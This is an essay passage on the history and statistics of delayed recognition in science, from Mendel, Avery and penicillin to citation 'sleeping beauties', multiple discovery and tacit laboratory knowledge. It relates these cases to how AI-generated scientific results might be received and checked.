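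Many historians agree with Brannigan that Mendel's paper acquired its modern meaning only in 1900. Its stated aim, in Abbott and Fairbanks's translation (*Experiments on Plant Hybrids by Gregor Mendel*, 2016), was "to follow the development of hybrids in their progeny", an established topic among plant breeders and botanists. Olby argues that Mendel had no clear concept of a gene. Mendel wrote the offspring of a hybrid as A + 2Aa + a, whereas someone who thought every plant carried two copies of each unit would have written AA + 2Aa + aa. Gliboff suggests that the paper was neither hard to find nor hard to understand in its own time, and that twentieth-century readers misunderstood it. *The Full Breadth of Mendel's Genetics* defends a more traditional reading, in which Mendel studied inheritance as well as hybrids.

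If the historians are even partly right, interpreters contributed some of the content of the 1900 breakthrough as well as publicizing it. Mendel's case is therefore a good example of what interpreters can do, but a weaker example of the harm caused by neglect. The three botanists said they had reached their results independently, so genetics might have begun at about the same time even if Mendel had never published.

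### Avery and premature discovery

In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty, of the Rockefeller Institute in New York, published evidence that genes are made of DNA. An extract from a dead virulent strain of pneumonia-causing bacteria could make a harmless strain grow a protective capsule, and the descendants of the changed bacteria kept the capsule. Enzymes that break down protein or RNA did not stop the extract from working, but an enzyme that breaks down DNA did.

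Stent used Avery's 1944 paper to define a *premature* discovery, one whose implications scientists cannot connect to generally accepted knowledge by a series of simple logical steps. Most biochemists in 1944 thought DNA repeated the same four units in the same order, so it could carry no more information than starch. Max Delbrück, a physicist turned biologist, called DNA "so stupid a substance", as quoted in Works in Progress' *How we learned what genes are made of*. At a 1950 symposium for the fiftieth anniversary of genetics, only one of twenty essayists gave Avery's work more than a passing mention.

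By then the chemist Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of DNA's four units differ between species. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase reported that a virus puts most of its DNA but little of its protein into the bacterium it infects. Stent recalled that opinion changed within months.

Historians have since questioned how much scientists neglected the 1944 paper. In *The Chemical Characterization of the Gene*, Stegenga (2011) found that other papers cited the 1944 paper more than 300 times between 1945 and 1954. Many of the citations were vague about what the paper proved, and Stegenga thinks this caution was reasonable. Alfred Mirsky, another Rockefeller scientist, argued that traces of protein in the extract might be responsible for its effect.

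Wyatt (1972), in *When does Information become Knowledge?*, offers more practical explanations. Avery's paper appeared in a medical journal, its title and summary did not mention genes or mutations, and most geneticists could not use the technique on the organisms they studied. Wyatt also notes that Hershey and Chase could not remove about 20% of the viral protein from their infected bacteria, yet no one raised contamination, the standard complaint against Avery. By 1952 biologists were more willing to believe that DNA carried heredity, and they accepted weaker evidence for it. Even then, opinion changed less suddenly than Stent remembered. Cobb (2016), in *A Speculative History of DNA*, reports that Hershey still doubted in 1953 that DNA was the sole carrier of heredity, and that an article in *Nature* allowed for protein genes as late as 1961.

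Stent agreed that people discussed the paper and claimed only that geneticists could do little with it, so a count of citations does not refute him. His account has more trouble explaining the response of Chargaff, a chemist who read the paper and straight away turned his laboratory over to nucleic acids, as the National Library of Medicine's *After the Discovery* recounts. Chargaff's results then removed the main reason for thinking DNA too simple to carry genetic information.

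Stent also thought that scientists are right to ignore premature claims, a view that critics and supporters discuss in *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*. His example was reports that an animal could acquire a memory by eating or being injected with tissue extract from a trained one. Few neurophysiologists checked, because nothing they knew about the brain made the claim plausible, and the experiments proved hard to repeat. Polanyi took the same view of his own theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces, which his colleagues rejected in the 1910s and came back to only in the 1950s. He held that they could not have acted otherwise. Scientists who ignore claims they cannot connect to existing knowledge will occasionally miss a discovery like Avery's, but they will avoid a great deal of work on errors. If AI systems greatly increase the number of unfamiliar claims, scientists will have more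 reason to work this way.

### Penicillin from mould to medicine

Penicillin's medical use was delayed because nobody could make enough of it. In 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, noticed that a mould had killed the bacteria around it on a culture plate. He published the result in 1929 and sent the mould to anyone who asked, but he could not purify the unstable antibacterial substance. In 1930 Cecil Paine, a pathologist in Sheffield, successfully treated eye infections in newborn babies with penicillin. Henry (2019), in *Etymologia*, says that its medical potential then went largely unexplored for ten years.

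*The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017) traces the revival to sulfa drugs, which showed in the 1930s that a chemical could cure bacterial infections. Ernst Chain, a biochemist at Oxford, came across Fleming's paper and suggested the project to Howard Florey, the head of his department. The department already had a culture of the mould, which Florey's predecessor had requested for a different purpose. Norman Heatley worked out how to grow it in quantity, and Chain purified the drug. In May 1940 the team infected eight mice with streptococci and gave penicillin to four of them. By morning only the treated mice were alive. The team treated its first patient, an Oxford policeman, in February 1941. He improved within a day but died after the supply ran out.

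British companies were too busy with the war to help, so Florey and Heatley flew to the United States that June. At a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, researchers greatly increased the yield by growing the mould on a waste product of making cornstarch. A strain from a mouldy cantaloupe produced six times as much penicillin as Fleming's. Drug companies then moved production from shallow dishes to deep, stirred tanks. Firms such as Pfizer already had experience growing mould to make the citric acid in soft drinks, according to *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History*. The biographical article *Alexander Fleming* describes how two federal agencies and more than twenty companies exchanged technical information freely. At the end of 1942 the country had enough penicillin for fewer than 100 patients, but by September 1943 it could supply the Allied forces.

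In 1943 scientists at a yeast and spirits factory in Delft, in the occupied Netherlands, secretly began trying to make penicillin. Fleming's 1929 paper was the only publication they had. They found a productive strain and isolated an extract. In the summer of 1944 a colleague passed them a Swiss journal that described the Allied methods, which helped them purify the drug. News of penicillin had leaked out by 1943, so they probably knew it was worth pursuing. Even so, their progress suggests that Fleming's paper contained enough to start from. In the 1930s nobody had combined that information with the right skills, a strong motive and money.

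### Theories that took a century to judge

Fleming could see dead bacteria on a plate, and the Oxford team could count living mice. Large theories can take far longer to judge, which may make them hard to use in training AI. In *reinforcement learning* on mathematics or code, a model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and the training makes the successful kinds more likely. This works well only if the check is quick and usually right.

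Astronomy shows that a quick check can badly mislead. In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus proposed that the planets go round the Sun, but his theory predicted their positions no better than Ptolemy's ancient Earth-centred one and wasn't clearly simpler. Ptolemy had used a device called the equant, an off-centre point from which a planet's motion looks steady. Copernicus disliked it and replaced it with small extra circles.

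Copernicus's theory explained why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, since this follows from the Earth's own motion. But Tycho Brahe's later system, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, explained it too. The phases of Venus, which Galileo observed in 1610, ruled out Ptolemy's system but fitted both of the others. A moving Earth should also make nearby stars shift slightly over the year, an effect called stellar parallax. Ancient critics of a Sun-centred system had objected that nobody could see this shift, and nobody measured it until Friedrich Bessel did in 1838.

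Astronomers accepted that the Earth moves long before Friedrich Bessel measured stellar parallax in 1838. Johannes Kepler's laws and Isaac Newton's theory of gravity had persuaded them, because the Earth's motion explained so much else. Their judgement was good, but no one had written it down as a rule that a program could apply. A model rewarded in 1543 for choosing the theory with the most accurate predictions would have learned to choose Ptolemy's.

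Prout's hypothesis is a harder case because more accurate data made it less plausible. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout suggested that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Many were close, but chlorine's was measured at 35.5, and more careful measurement gave 35.46. Prout's supporters blamed impurities that no chemical process could remove. In the 1910s chemists realised that an element can be a mixture of isotopes, atoms that behave alike chemically but differ in weight. Chlorine consists mostly of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37. Prout's supporters had therefore been roughly right for about a century, even though the measurements counted against them.

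Stubbornness does not always succeed, though. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he predicted. The same reasoning about Mercury led them to look for a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist. Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit in 1915. Rewarding results would have encouraged this kind of reasoning in the case of Neptune and discouraged it in the case of Vulcan.

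Developers cannot train a model directly on verdicts that take a century to arrive. They could use past cases, but there are few of them, and a model trained on any history has already seen their outcomes. This does not prove that AI cannot produce a new theory. Newton had no such training signal either, and abilities that a model learns on quickly checked problems may transfer to others. The proofs of 2026 suggest that they transfer well when somebody has already stated the question. Part of the delay in the historical cases also came from instruments, since Bessel needed a better telescope. It remains uncertain whether a model trained on quickly checked problems would keep pursuing a promising theory while the current data favoured its rival.

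### AlphaFold and the institutions before it

Biologists were able to judge AlphaFold within months because they had spent decades building the means to do so. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures, opened in 1971 with seven entries. By 2020 it held about 170,000, and AlphaFold was trained on them.

The test came from CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years since 1994. Its organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have determined but not yet released. Teams predict the structures, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements. In 2020 the second version of AlphaFold had a median accuracy score of 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regarded about 90 as comparable to experiment. Few people in the field disputed the result, because no team could have seen the answers.

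Google DeepMind published AlphaFold's code in 2021 and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, built a database that grew to more than 200 million predicted protein structures within a year. Each prediction includes a confidence score for each part of the protein, so biologists can tell which parts to rely on.

Laboratories quickly used the predictions. During the 2020 contest, AlphaFold's model of one protein allowed Andrei Lupas's group in Tübingen to interpret measurements that the group had been unable to make sense of for about ten years. In 2024 a team led by Andrea Pauli in Vienna reported that AlphaFold had predicted that three sperm proteins form a complex. The team tested the prediction in zebrafish and mice and showed that the complex helps sperm attach to eggs.

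AlphaFold therefore supports the causal claim mainly because of the work that preceded it. Structural biologists had agreed on a question, shared their data and set up a fair test. In a field without shared data and a fair test, a similar program would have had less to learn from, and its makers would have had more trouble convincing anyone that it worked.

### Fast uptake and the limits of case histories

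Many other findings spread quickly. In 1935 French scientists identified sulfanilamide as the active part of Prontosil, a German drug that had puzzled researchers because it cured infected animals but did nothing in a test tube. Gaynes reports that sulfanilamide and several related drugs were on the market within two years. Doctors were using X-rays on patients within weeks of Röntgen's announcement. According to a study that Stegenga mentions, the 1953 paper on the double helix became the most cited paper *Nature* published that decade. In 1776 Cavendish stated, without publishing his experiments, that sea water conducts electricity 100 times better than rain water. Other scientists accepted this at once because they trusted his accuracy.

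An inventor may need little institutional help if users can see for themselves that an invention works. Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur* tells how the physicist Eric Betzig, years after leaving Bell Labs, built a new kind of microscope with Harald Hess in Hess's living room in 2005. The parts cost about $25,000. The microscope gave biologists something they already wanted, and many molecular biology laboratories now have versions of it. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall had a harder time with their evidence that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, because accepting it meant giving up an existing explanation. Most doctors believed that bacteria could not survive in the stomach, and official advice to treat ulcers with antibiotics came more than a decade after Warren and Marshall presented their evidence.

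These cases show that delay can happen and suggest why, but they cannot show how often, because writers choose them for making good stories. Olby, following the historian Paul Forman, warns that scientists like their discipline to have a founder who was ahead of his time, and that celebrations of the founder tend to exaggerate the neglect. On the other hand, a finding that disappears for good leaves no record. Cavendish's packets came close to disappearing, because Maxwell needed several years to locate and obtain them after Harris died in 1867.

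Historians also can't rerun events to see what would have happened if a finding had received more help, or if it had never been made. Cobb imagines that Avery died during an operation in 1934 and sketches four other ways biologists might have learned what genes are made of. He concludes that someone would inevitably have found out, though probably later. But scientists did eventually understand Avery's finding, as they did Mendel's and most of the others here. We usually learn that a result was neglected because somebody later found it again, so the known cases are mostly ones in which neglect delayed a finding rather than losing it permanently.

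## Citation statistics and natural experiments on follow-up research

Statistics can cover ordinary papers as well as the findings that people chose to write case histories about. They usually count citations, the references that later papers make to earlier ones. Citation records show how often scientists take up a paper long after its publication. When an event such as a war or a death creates a natural experiment, these records can also show how much one part of a scientific community mattered to follow-up research.

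### How often recognition comes late

In *delayed recognition*, scientists ignore a published finding for years and then take it up. *Sleeping Beauties in science* (van Raan, 2004) reported the first large count, based on a search of about 20 million articles. It classed a paper as deeply asleep if it received at most one citation a year on average, excluding self-citations. Of roughly a million articles from 1988, 41 were deeply asleep for ten years and then received 21 to 30 citations in the next four, and another seven received more.

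The number of such papers falls steeply as the criteria get stricter. In van Raan's formula, it is proportional to *s*^(−2.7) × *c*ₛ^(2.5) × *c*ᵥᵥ^(−6.6), where *s* is the length of the sleep, *c*ₛ is the number of citations during it, and *c*ᵥᵥ is the number in the four years afterwards. If the other variables stay the same, doubling the length of the sleep divides the number of papers by about 6.5, and doubling the citations in the four years afterwards divides it by almost 100.

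The most extreme case was a 1986 paper on supergravity by the physicist Larry Romans, which nobody cited for ten years and which then received 64 citations in four. By then, string theorists had rediscovered the effect it described without relying on the paper, as the botanists of 1900 said they had done with Mendel's work. Joseph Polchinski was the first to cite it, after a colleague remembered the paper, which had come from their own institute in Santa Barbara.

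Van Raan's count depends on where the cutoffs lie. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, replaced them with a score that they call the *beauty coefficient*. Let *c*(*t*) be the citations a paper receives in year *t* after publication, and let *t*ₘ be the year in which it receives the most. Draw a straight line from the first year's citations to the peak:

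ℓ(*t*) = *c*(0) + [*c*(*t*ₘ) − *c*(0)] × *t* / *t*ₘ

The coefficient adds up how far the paper falls below this line each year, divided by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none:

*B* = Σ [ℓ(*t*) − *c*(*t*)] / max{1, *c*(*t*)}, summed from *t* = 0 to *t* = *t*ₘ

For a paper with yearly citations of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, the peak comes in year 4 and the line rises by 2.5 a year:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
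|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, *c*(*t*) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Line, ℓ(*t*) | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Contribution to *B* | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 0 |

The total is 15. If the same ten citations had come in year 8, with none before then, *B* would be 35. A paper whose citations climbed steadily, say 0, 2, 5, 7 and 10, would score about 0.3.

Ke and colleagues calculated *B* for 22,379,244 papers in the Web of Science, which covers most fields, and 384,649 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society, using records that span more than a century. Most papers scored low, but the scores formed a continuous range up to the extremes, with no natural cutoff between sleepers and other papers. About 1% of the Web of Science papers scored 33 or more, close to the score of the paper that waited eight years for its ten citations. Chance does not explain the high scores. The researchers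 randomly shuffled the physics citations, keeping each paper's citation total the same and allowing no paper to cite a later one. No paper scored above 30 after the shuffling, whereas a 1951 paper had scored 1,722 in the real data.

Van Raan found sleepers to be very rare, and Ke and colleagues concluded that they are "not exceptional". These results are compatible because Van Raan counted papers that passed a demanding test within 14 years, while Ke and colleagues measured a tendency that many papers have to some degree, over a much longer period. Long delays are uncommon but frequent enough to make a paper's first few years a poor guide to its eventual use. People who judge the AI results of 2026 by their early uptake could therefore misjudge them.

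The late citations often came from other fields. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80% received at least three-quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. Citations to a 1958 recipe for making graphite oxide began to rise sharply in 2007, after physicists had isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and chemists wanted ways to produce it. Citations to Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data took off in 2002, when many fields had large data sets to simplify. These papers had been correct and readable from the start but had lacked a community to apply them.

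### What citations miss

The list of top sleepers also shows how citations can mislead. It includes the 1935 paper in which Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics was incomplete, and dates its awakening to 1994. But physicists had not overlooked the paper. Niels Bohr replied to it within months, and in 1964 John Bell built on it to prove one of the best-known theorems in physics. Its citations rose in the 1990s as the number of physicists working on entanglement, the effect it described, grew enormously.

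*Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated beauty coefficients, which measure delayed recognition, for 852,919 papers, once from citations in other papers and once from citations in patents. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.09, so inventors were hardly more likely to be slow to cite a paper that scientists had been slow to cite.

Researchers don't always cite the resources they use. In *Quantifying the impact of biobanks and cohort studies*, Dorantes-Gilardi et al. (2025) found that, on average, 41.1% of articles drawing on a biobank (a store of human samples and medical data) cited none of the papers that describe it. Databases can also credit citations to the wrong paper. According to *The man who studied delayed recognition, and then suffered it* (2026), the Web of Science at one point credited a single paper with the citations of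 52 articles from one 1980 issue of a periodical.

A citation also doesn't show that the person citing a paper understood it or thought it was correct, as the vague early references to Avery's work on DNA illustrate. The largest gap in the citation evidence is papers with no recorded citations. These made up more than a third of the roughly 35 million papers in the Web of Science when Ke and colleagues used it, and their analysis left them out. Most were probably of little interest, but some may be valuable work that nobody has noticed yet, and citation counts can't distinguish those from the rest.

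### Swanson's unread connection

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a way to look for neglected knowledge without waiting for somebody to cite it. In 1986 he compared two sets of medical papers that hardly ever cited each other. One set reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold or stress painfully narrows the blood vessels in the fingers and toes, tended to have thick blood and platelets that clumped together easily. The other reported that eating fish oil thinned the blood, reduced clumping and relaxed blood vessels. Nobody had published the obvious inference that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

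Swanson reasoned that if one literature shows that A affects B, and another shows that B affects C, then A might affect C, even if no one has published that idea. He called such links "undiscovered public knowledge". In 1989 a small controlled trial found that fish oil helped Raynaud's patients tolerate cold, but only those whose condition was not caused by another illness.

Each half of the connection had already passed through journals and found readers, so neither was a sleeper. The connection still needed an interpreter who had read both halves. Language models seem well suited to this job because they have learned from far more fields than any doctor has. But Swanson had only a hypothesis, and physicians had to recruit patients to find out which ones it was true for.

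### Multiple discovery

If Swanson had not noticed the link, someone else might have. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus and the theory of natural selection. The sociologist Robert Merton later analysed 264 such *multiples* with Elinor Barber. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, and the other 17 had between five and nine.

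Newton and Leibniz were very different people working in different countries, but they had inherited the same problems about curves and much the same algebra. When two such people reach the same result within a few years of each other, their shared background explains the timing better than anything special about either of them. Merton therefore thought that most discoveries become nearly inevitable once the groundwork for them exists. He still believed in genius, by which he meant the ability to make alone the discoveries that would otherwise have taken a group of less able scientists.

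The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton objected in 1979 that chance could produce the same pattern. Suppose many people independently attempt each possible discovery, each with a small chance of success. The number who succeed then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* discoverers is μ^*k* × e^(−μ) / *k*!, where μ is the average number. The historian Derek de Solla Price had already noticed that Merton's figures resemble this distribution with μ = 1. For 1,000 possible discoveries, the formula gives 184 with two discoverers, 61 with three and 15 with four, which is close to Merton's 179, 51 and 17. It gives only about four discoveries with five or more discoverers, compared with Merton's 17.

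The same formula predicts that 368 of the 1,000 will have no discoverer. So a long list of multiples does not show that discoveries are inevitable, because such a list could occur even if more than a third of possible discoveries were never made. The good fit is weak evidence for the model, however, because Merton's list came from histories of science and not from a sample of everything scientists had found.

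Later researchers tried to take such a sample, and Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews their results. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk per project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, where teams deposit protein structures confidentially before publication, 2.9% of proteins involved more than one team. Under the Poisson model with μ = 1, that share would be about 42%. A share of 3% implies that μ is about 0.06 and that about 94% of possible findings go unmade in the period concerned.

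Clancy turns these rates into odds of rediscovery. If someone abandons an idea, and the chance that another person will publish it stays at 2 to 3% a year, there is a 54 to 67% chance that nobody will have published it after 20 years. The yearly chance may not be constant, and it differs greatly between ideas. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people can tell will be important, and rare for the rest.

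If discoveries depend mostly on shared preparation, they do not require a rare kind of mind, and an AI system that has learned from the whole literature has more of that preparation than any one person. But much of the credit for its discoveries then belongs to the people who did the preparing, and the system may only have made them sooner than one of those people would have. The argument that AI only saved time is weak for the Riemann hypothesis, which well-prepared mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years, and stronger for results that several groups were close to. Simonton's model also assumes that people search independently, but copies of one AI model share blind spots and so are not independent.

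### Access to biological materials

The rates of multiple discovery suggest that a neglected finding often has no substitute, so it matters whether institutions can make follow-up research more likely. Follow-up is particularly difficult in biology, because a paper about a cell line is of limited use to someone who can't obtain the cells or be sure what they are. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, dozens of supposedly different human cell lines turned out to contain HeLa cells, which all descend from one woman's cancer. To prevent these problems, biological resource centres store cells, microbes and DNA, check their identity, and send samples to anyone who qualifies.

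Papers whose materials are in such a centre get more citations, but this is weak evidence that the centre increases citations, since scientists are more likely to deposit materials that are already important. Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, avoided this problem by studying materials that moved to the American Type Culture Collection in Virginia, the largest centre in the world, after the papers had appeared. The materials moved as part of whole collections, often for reasons unrelated to the materials themselves. Furman and Stern used a method called *difference-in-differences*, comparing the change in citations to these papers with the change for similar papers whose materials had not moved.

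MIT News' *How research goes viral* reports that each group had 108 papers and that citations to those with transferred materials rose by 57 to 135%. The gain was 70% for articles in leading journals and 116% for those in lesser-known ones. In the working version of the study, Furman and Stern (2006) found that important materials did tend to end up in such centres, but that depositing them had a separate effect that grew over time.

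This is some of the best evidence for the causal claim, because the findings were already published and did not change, yet follow-up research increased when an institution took charge of the materials. The study is small, covers a single kind of institution, and can't fully separate the effect of easier access from that of greater confidence that the cells were correctly labeled. The larger gain for obscure journals suggests that confidence mattered, because readers had less reason to trust those papers. Dorantes-Gilardi and colleagues similarly found that biobanks more open to outside researchers tended to have more impact, but this is only a correlation, and good biobanks may attract outsiders.

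### The same discovery from a university and a firm

Institutions also affect which findings people notice. In *Made in academia*, Bikard (2018) used simultaneous discoveries to separate the content of a finding from its origin. When two teams make the same discovery at about the same time, journals sometimes publish both papers, and an inventor can cite either of these "paper twins". Bikard collected 39 sets of twins in which at least one paper came from a university and at least one from a company. The sets contained 90 papers, and he checked which ones were cited in 479 later patents.

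Patents were 23% less likely to cite the academic paper than its industrial twin. Differences in the authors' status, their social networks and the details of the papers did not seem to explain the gap. Bikard argues that inventors can't read everything, so they use the address on a paper as a cue. They expect companies to work on things with commercial value, and they worry that academic results will not hold up. Estimates of how often academic studies can be reproduced have ranged from 11% to 49%.

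The study covers only 39 discoveries, and lawyers and patent examiners supply some of the citations in patents. But Bikard also interviewed 50 scientists and inventors, and their accounts supported the view that the citations reflected attention. Readers who treat identical findings differently depending on their source may well do the same with findings from AI. The study does not show whether an AI label would attract them or put them off.

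### Science cut off by the First World War

Furman and Stern measured the effect of adding an institution, while Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the effect of severing links between scientific communities. The First World War separated the scientists of Germany, Austria-Hungary and their allies from those of Britain, France and, later, the United States. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926.

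Date stamps in Harvard's library show that a leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the First World War, about 500 in 1917, and still about 100 in the early 1920s. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. The share of citations that went to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85% relative to citations of work from home. Citations of enemy research from before the war did not fall in this way, which suggests that scientists had not seen the new papers and were not simply refusing to credit them. The titles of papers from the two sides also grew less alike, so the separated communities did not just make the same discoveries in parallel.

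The economists estimated the effect on research by comparing fields that had relied on foreign work with fields that had not. American biochemists had relied heavily on work from Germany, which then led their subject, while American biologists had relied more on one another's work. After 1914 the biochemists' output in top journals fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Across all the fields and countries in the study, scientists who had relied on foreign research also produced less work that led to a Nobel nomination and fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The loss was at least twice as large for those who had relied on the most cited 1% of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3%, and it was largest for the most productive scientists.

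War disrupts research in other ways, so the economists checked whether something else explained their results. The results held when they left out chemists, many of whom had gone to work on weapons, and when they allowed for everything that affected a whole field on one side in a given year. They also found no sign in more than 6,500 obituaries that the scientists who relied on foreign work had died at a higher rate. But the biochemists lost both German journals and German colleagues, and it's impossible to tell from the data how much of the damage came from each loss. An AI system with a good library has the journals, so it would be at a disadvantage only to the extent that scientists learned things from one another that they did not write down.

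Iaria and colleagues point out that papers can now be shared almost for free, and that the main difficulty is finding the frontier research among the millions published. If the best 1% of papers matter most, a flood of new results could cut scientists off from them almost as a blockade did, unless somebody sorts the results.

### Fields after a star scientist dies

Communities can also keep findings out. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. The economists compared 3,076 narrow subfields where these scientists had been active with 31,142 subfields of similarly eminent scientists who had not died.

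After a star's death, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while papers by other scientists rose by 8.6%. Within five years these outsiders had made up for the whole decline. Most came from other fields. They worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on different literature, and the growth was concentrated in papers that did not cite the star. The number of outsiders' papers in the most cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter did not rise.

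The stars had seldom blocked anyone directly, since few held editorial posts or sat on government grant panels. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge them. Outsiders still entered less often in fields where the star's collaborators formed a tight group or controlled access to funding and journals. So the people who check, explain and extend one set of findings can also discourage others from offering different ones.

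The drop among collaborators shows that the stars had helped some researchers too, and the total number of papers changed little. Citations show that more people used the newcomers' work, not that it was better. An AI agent has no career to risk by contradicting a famous professor, but it would still need people with careers to publish its results and pay for the experiments. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their figures to fields with a different structure, such as pure mathematics, where teams are extremely small, or particle physics, where a few huge teams dominate.

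## Unwritten laboratory knowledge and robot laboratories

When the First World War cut American biochemists off from Germany, they may have lost tacit knowledge as well as journals. Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the 1950s, using bicycle riding as one example. A cyclist who begins to tip over steers towards the fall. For a given tilt, the tightness of the curve must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so a cyclist going half as fast must turn four times as tightly. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and nobody learns to ride by memorising it.

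### Building the TEA laser

The sociologist Harry Collins studied how much scientists depend on such skills. According to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he wandered through the laboratories at the University of Essex in 1970 while looking for a thesis topic, and ended up writing about a group that was trying to copy a new laser.

This was the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser, which uses carbon dioxide at about the pressure of ordinary air. Higher pressure gives more power, but an electric discharge in dense gas tends to form an arc instead of energising the gas evenly. In 1968 a Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem by sending the discharge across the laser's axis rather than along it, in pulses too short for an arc to build up. The laboratory kept the laser secret until 1970. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) follows the attempts of two British government laboratories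 and five university departments to build their own. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

Most British physicists heard about the TEA laser from a short note in *New Scientist*. A more detailed journal article appeared in June 1970, and many others followed. But nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports, although several had tried. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

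The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Many failed after the first visit and had to go back with more questions. Two groups tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed.

Part of the difficulty was that even successful builders did not know which details mattered. One laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant, and a Canadian scientist noticed this only because of earlier experience. Another laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to cut them very precisely, which it found impossible. Yet a second British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister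 rail.

Scientists also withheld information from their rivals. One told Collins that visitors got the truth, "but not the whole truth". Collins acknowledged that a new experimental field was an unusually good place to find tacit knowledge. Personal contact was not essential, since a British and a French laboratory each built a more advanced version within about six months of the Canadians, apparently independently.

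### Measuring the quality of sapphire

In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) found much the same pattern in a measurement. A crystal vibrates when struck, and its quality factor, *Q*, describes how slowly the vibration fades. *Q* equals π*fτ*, where *f* is the number of vibrations per second and *τ* is the time the vibration takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size. Physicists wanted high-*Q* mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors because the mirrors' own vibrations would interfere less with the signal.

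For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire. The crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so *τ* would have been about 53 minutes. Groups in the United States, Australia and Scotland got much lower values, and some Western physicists doubted the Russian ones.

To measure *Q*, a physicist hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread, pumps out the air, sets the crystal vibrating and tracks the vibration with a laser. Energy can leak into the thread, the clamp above it or the remaining air, and any leak lowers the measured *Q*. Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow, but they got no high values. Checkhov returned in June 1999, and after another week of work the group measured the first high value outside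 Russia.

The Glasgow physicists said they mainly learned patience from Checkhov. They had tended to accept a value when several runs agreed, whereas he would make tiny adjustments for days before believing it. He saved time by using a poorer vacuum for trial runs, which halved the two and a half hours of pumping. He also used very short threads, which were less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal, and fine silk in place of Glasgow's steel piano wire.

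The thread needed grease, and the Russians had mentioned pork fat in a book, but no one could describe the right amount in words. The crystal wobbled if there was too much, and the thread stuck and slipped if there was too little. Checkhov sometimes drew the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, and the Glasgow group found by trial and error that only some people had suitable skin.

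The visits also gave the Glasgow group a reason to persist. They once spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging a crystal Checkhov had left with them, without success. He then checked his notebooks and told them the crystal was not as good as he had said. They still believed the Russian results because they had watched him work. Someone who knew only the published numbers would have had good reason to give up.

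### What AI models have not read

Georgescu and Narayanamurti apply Collins's findings to AI in *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?* They compare scientific knowledge to an iceberg. The tip is what journals, books and preprints contain. Just below the waterline are notebooks, manuals and technical reports, which are hard to find, and below those is what people know only from experience. AI models learn mainly from the tip, and probably not from all of it. Only about 35% of the publications in Dimensions, a large index, are free to read, and publishers' known deals with AI companies raise the share available to those companies to just under half.

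Published papers also leave out most failures. Doctoral students learn what doesn't work by trying it or asking a technician, and a laboratory loses some of that knowledge when the technician retires. Georgescu and Narayanamurti conclude that a model trained on papers will have information about what worked but little about how or why, and that truly new discoveries will be difficult for it in many fields.

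They also wrote that automated research had produced no major breakthroughs, but the proofs of 2026 have made that out of date. They had allowed for an exception, since they regard mathematics as one of the best-documented disciplines. But mathematics also differs from laboratory science in that a computer can check a proof without waiting for anything to grow or react. If quick checking explains AI's success better than good documentation does, then AI should also do well in laboratories where experiments are fast and cheap, even if papers leave out some of the knowledge needed to do them.

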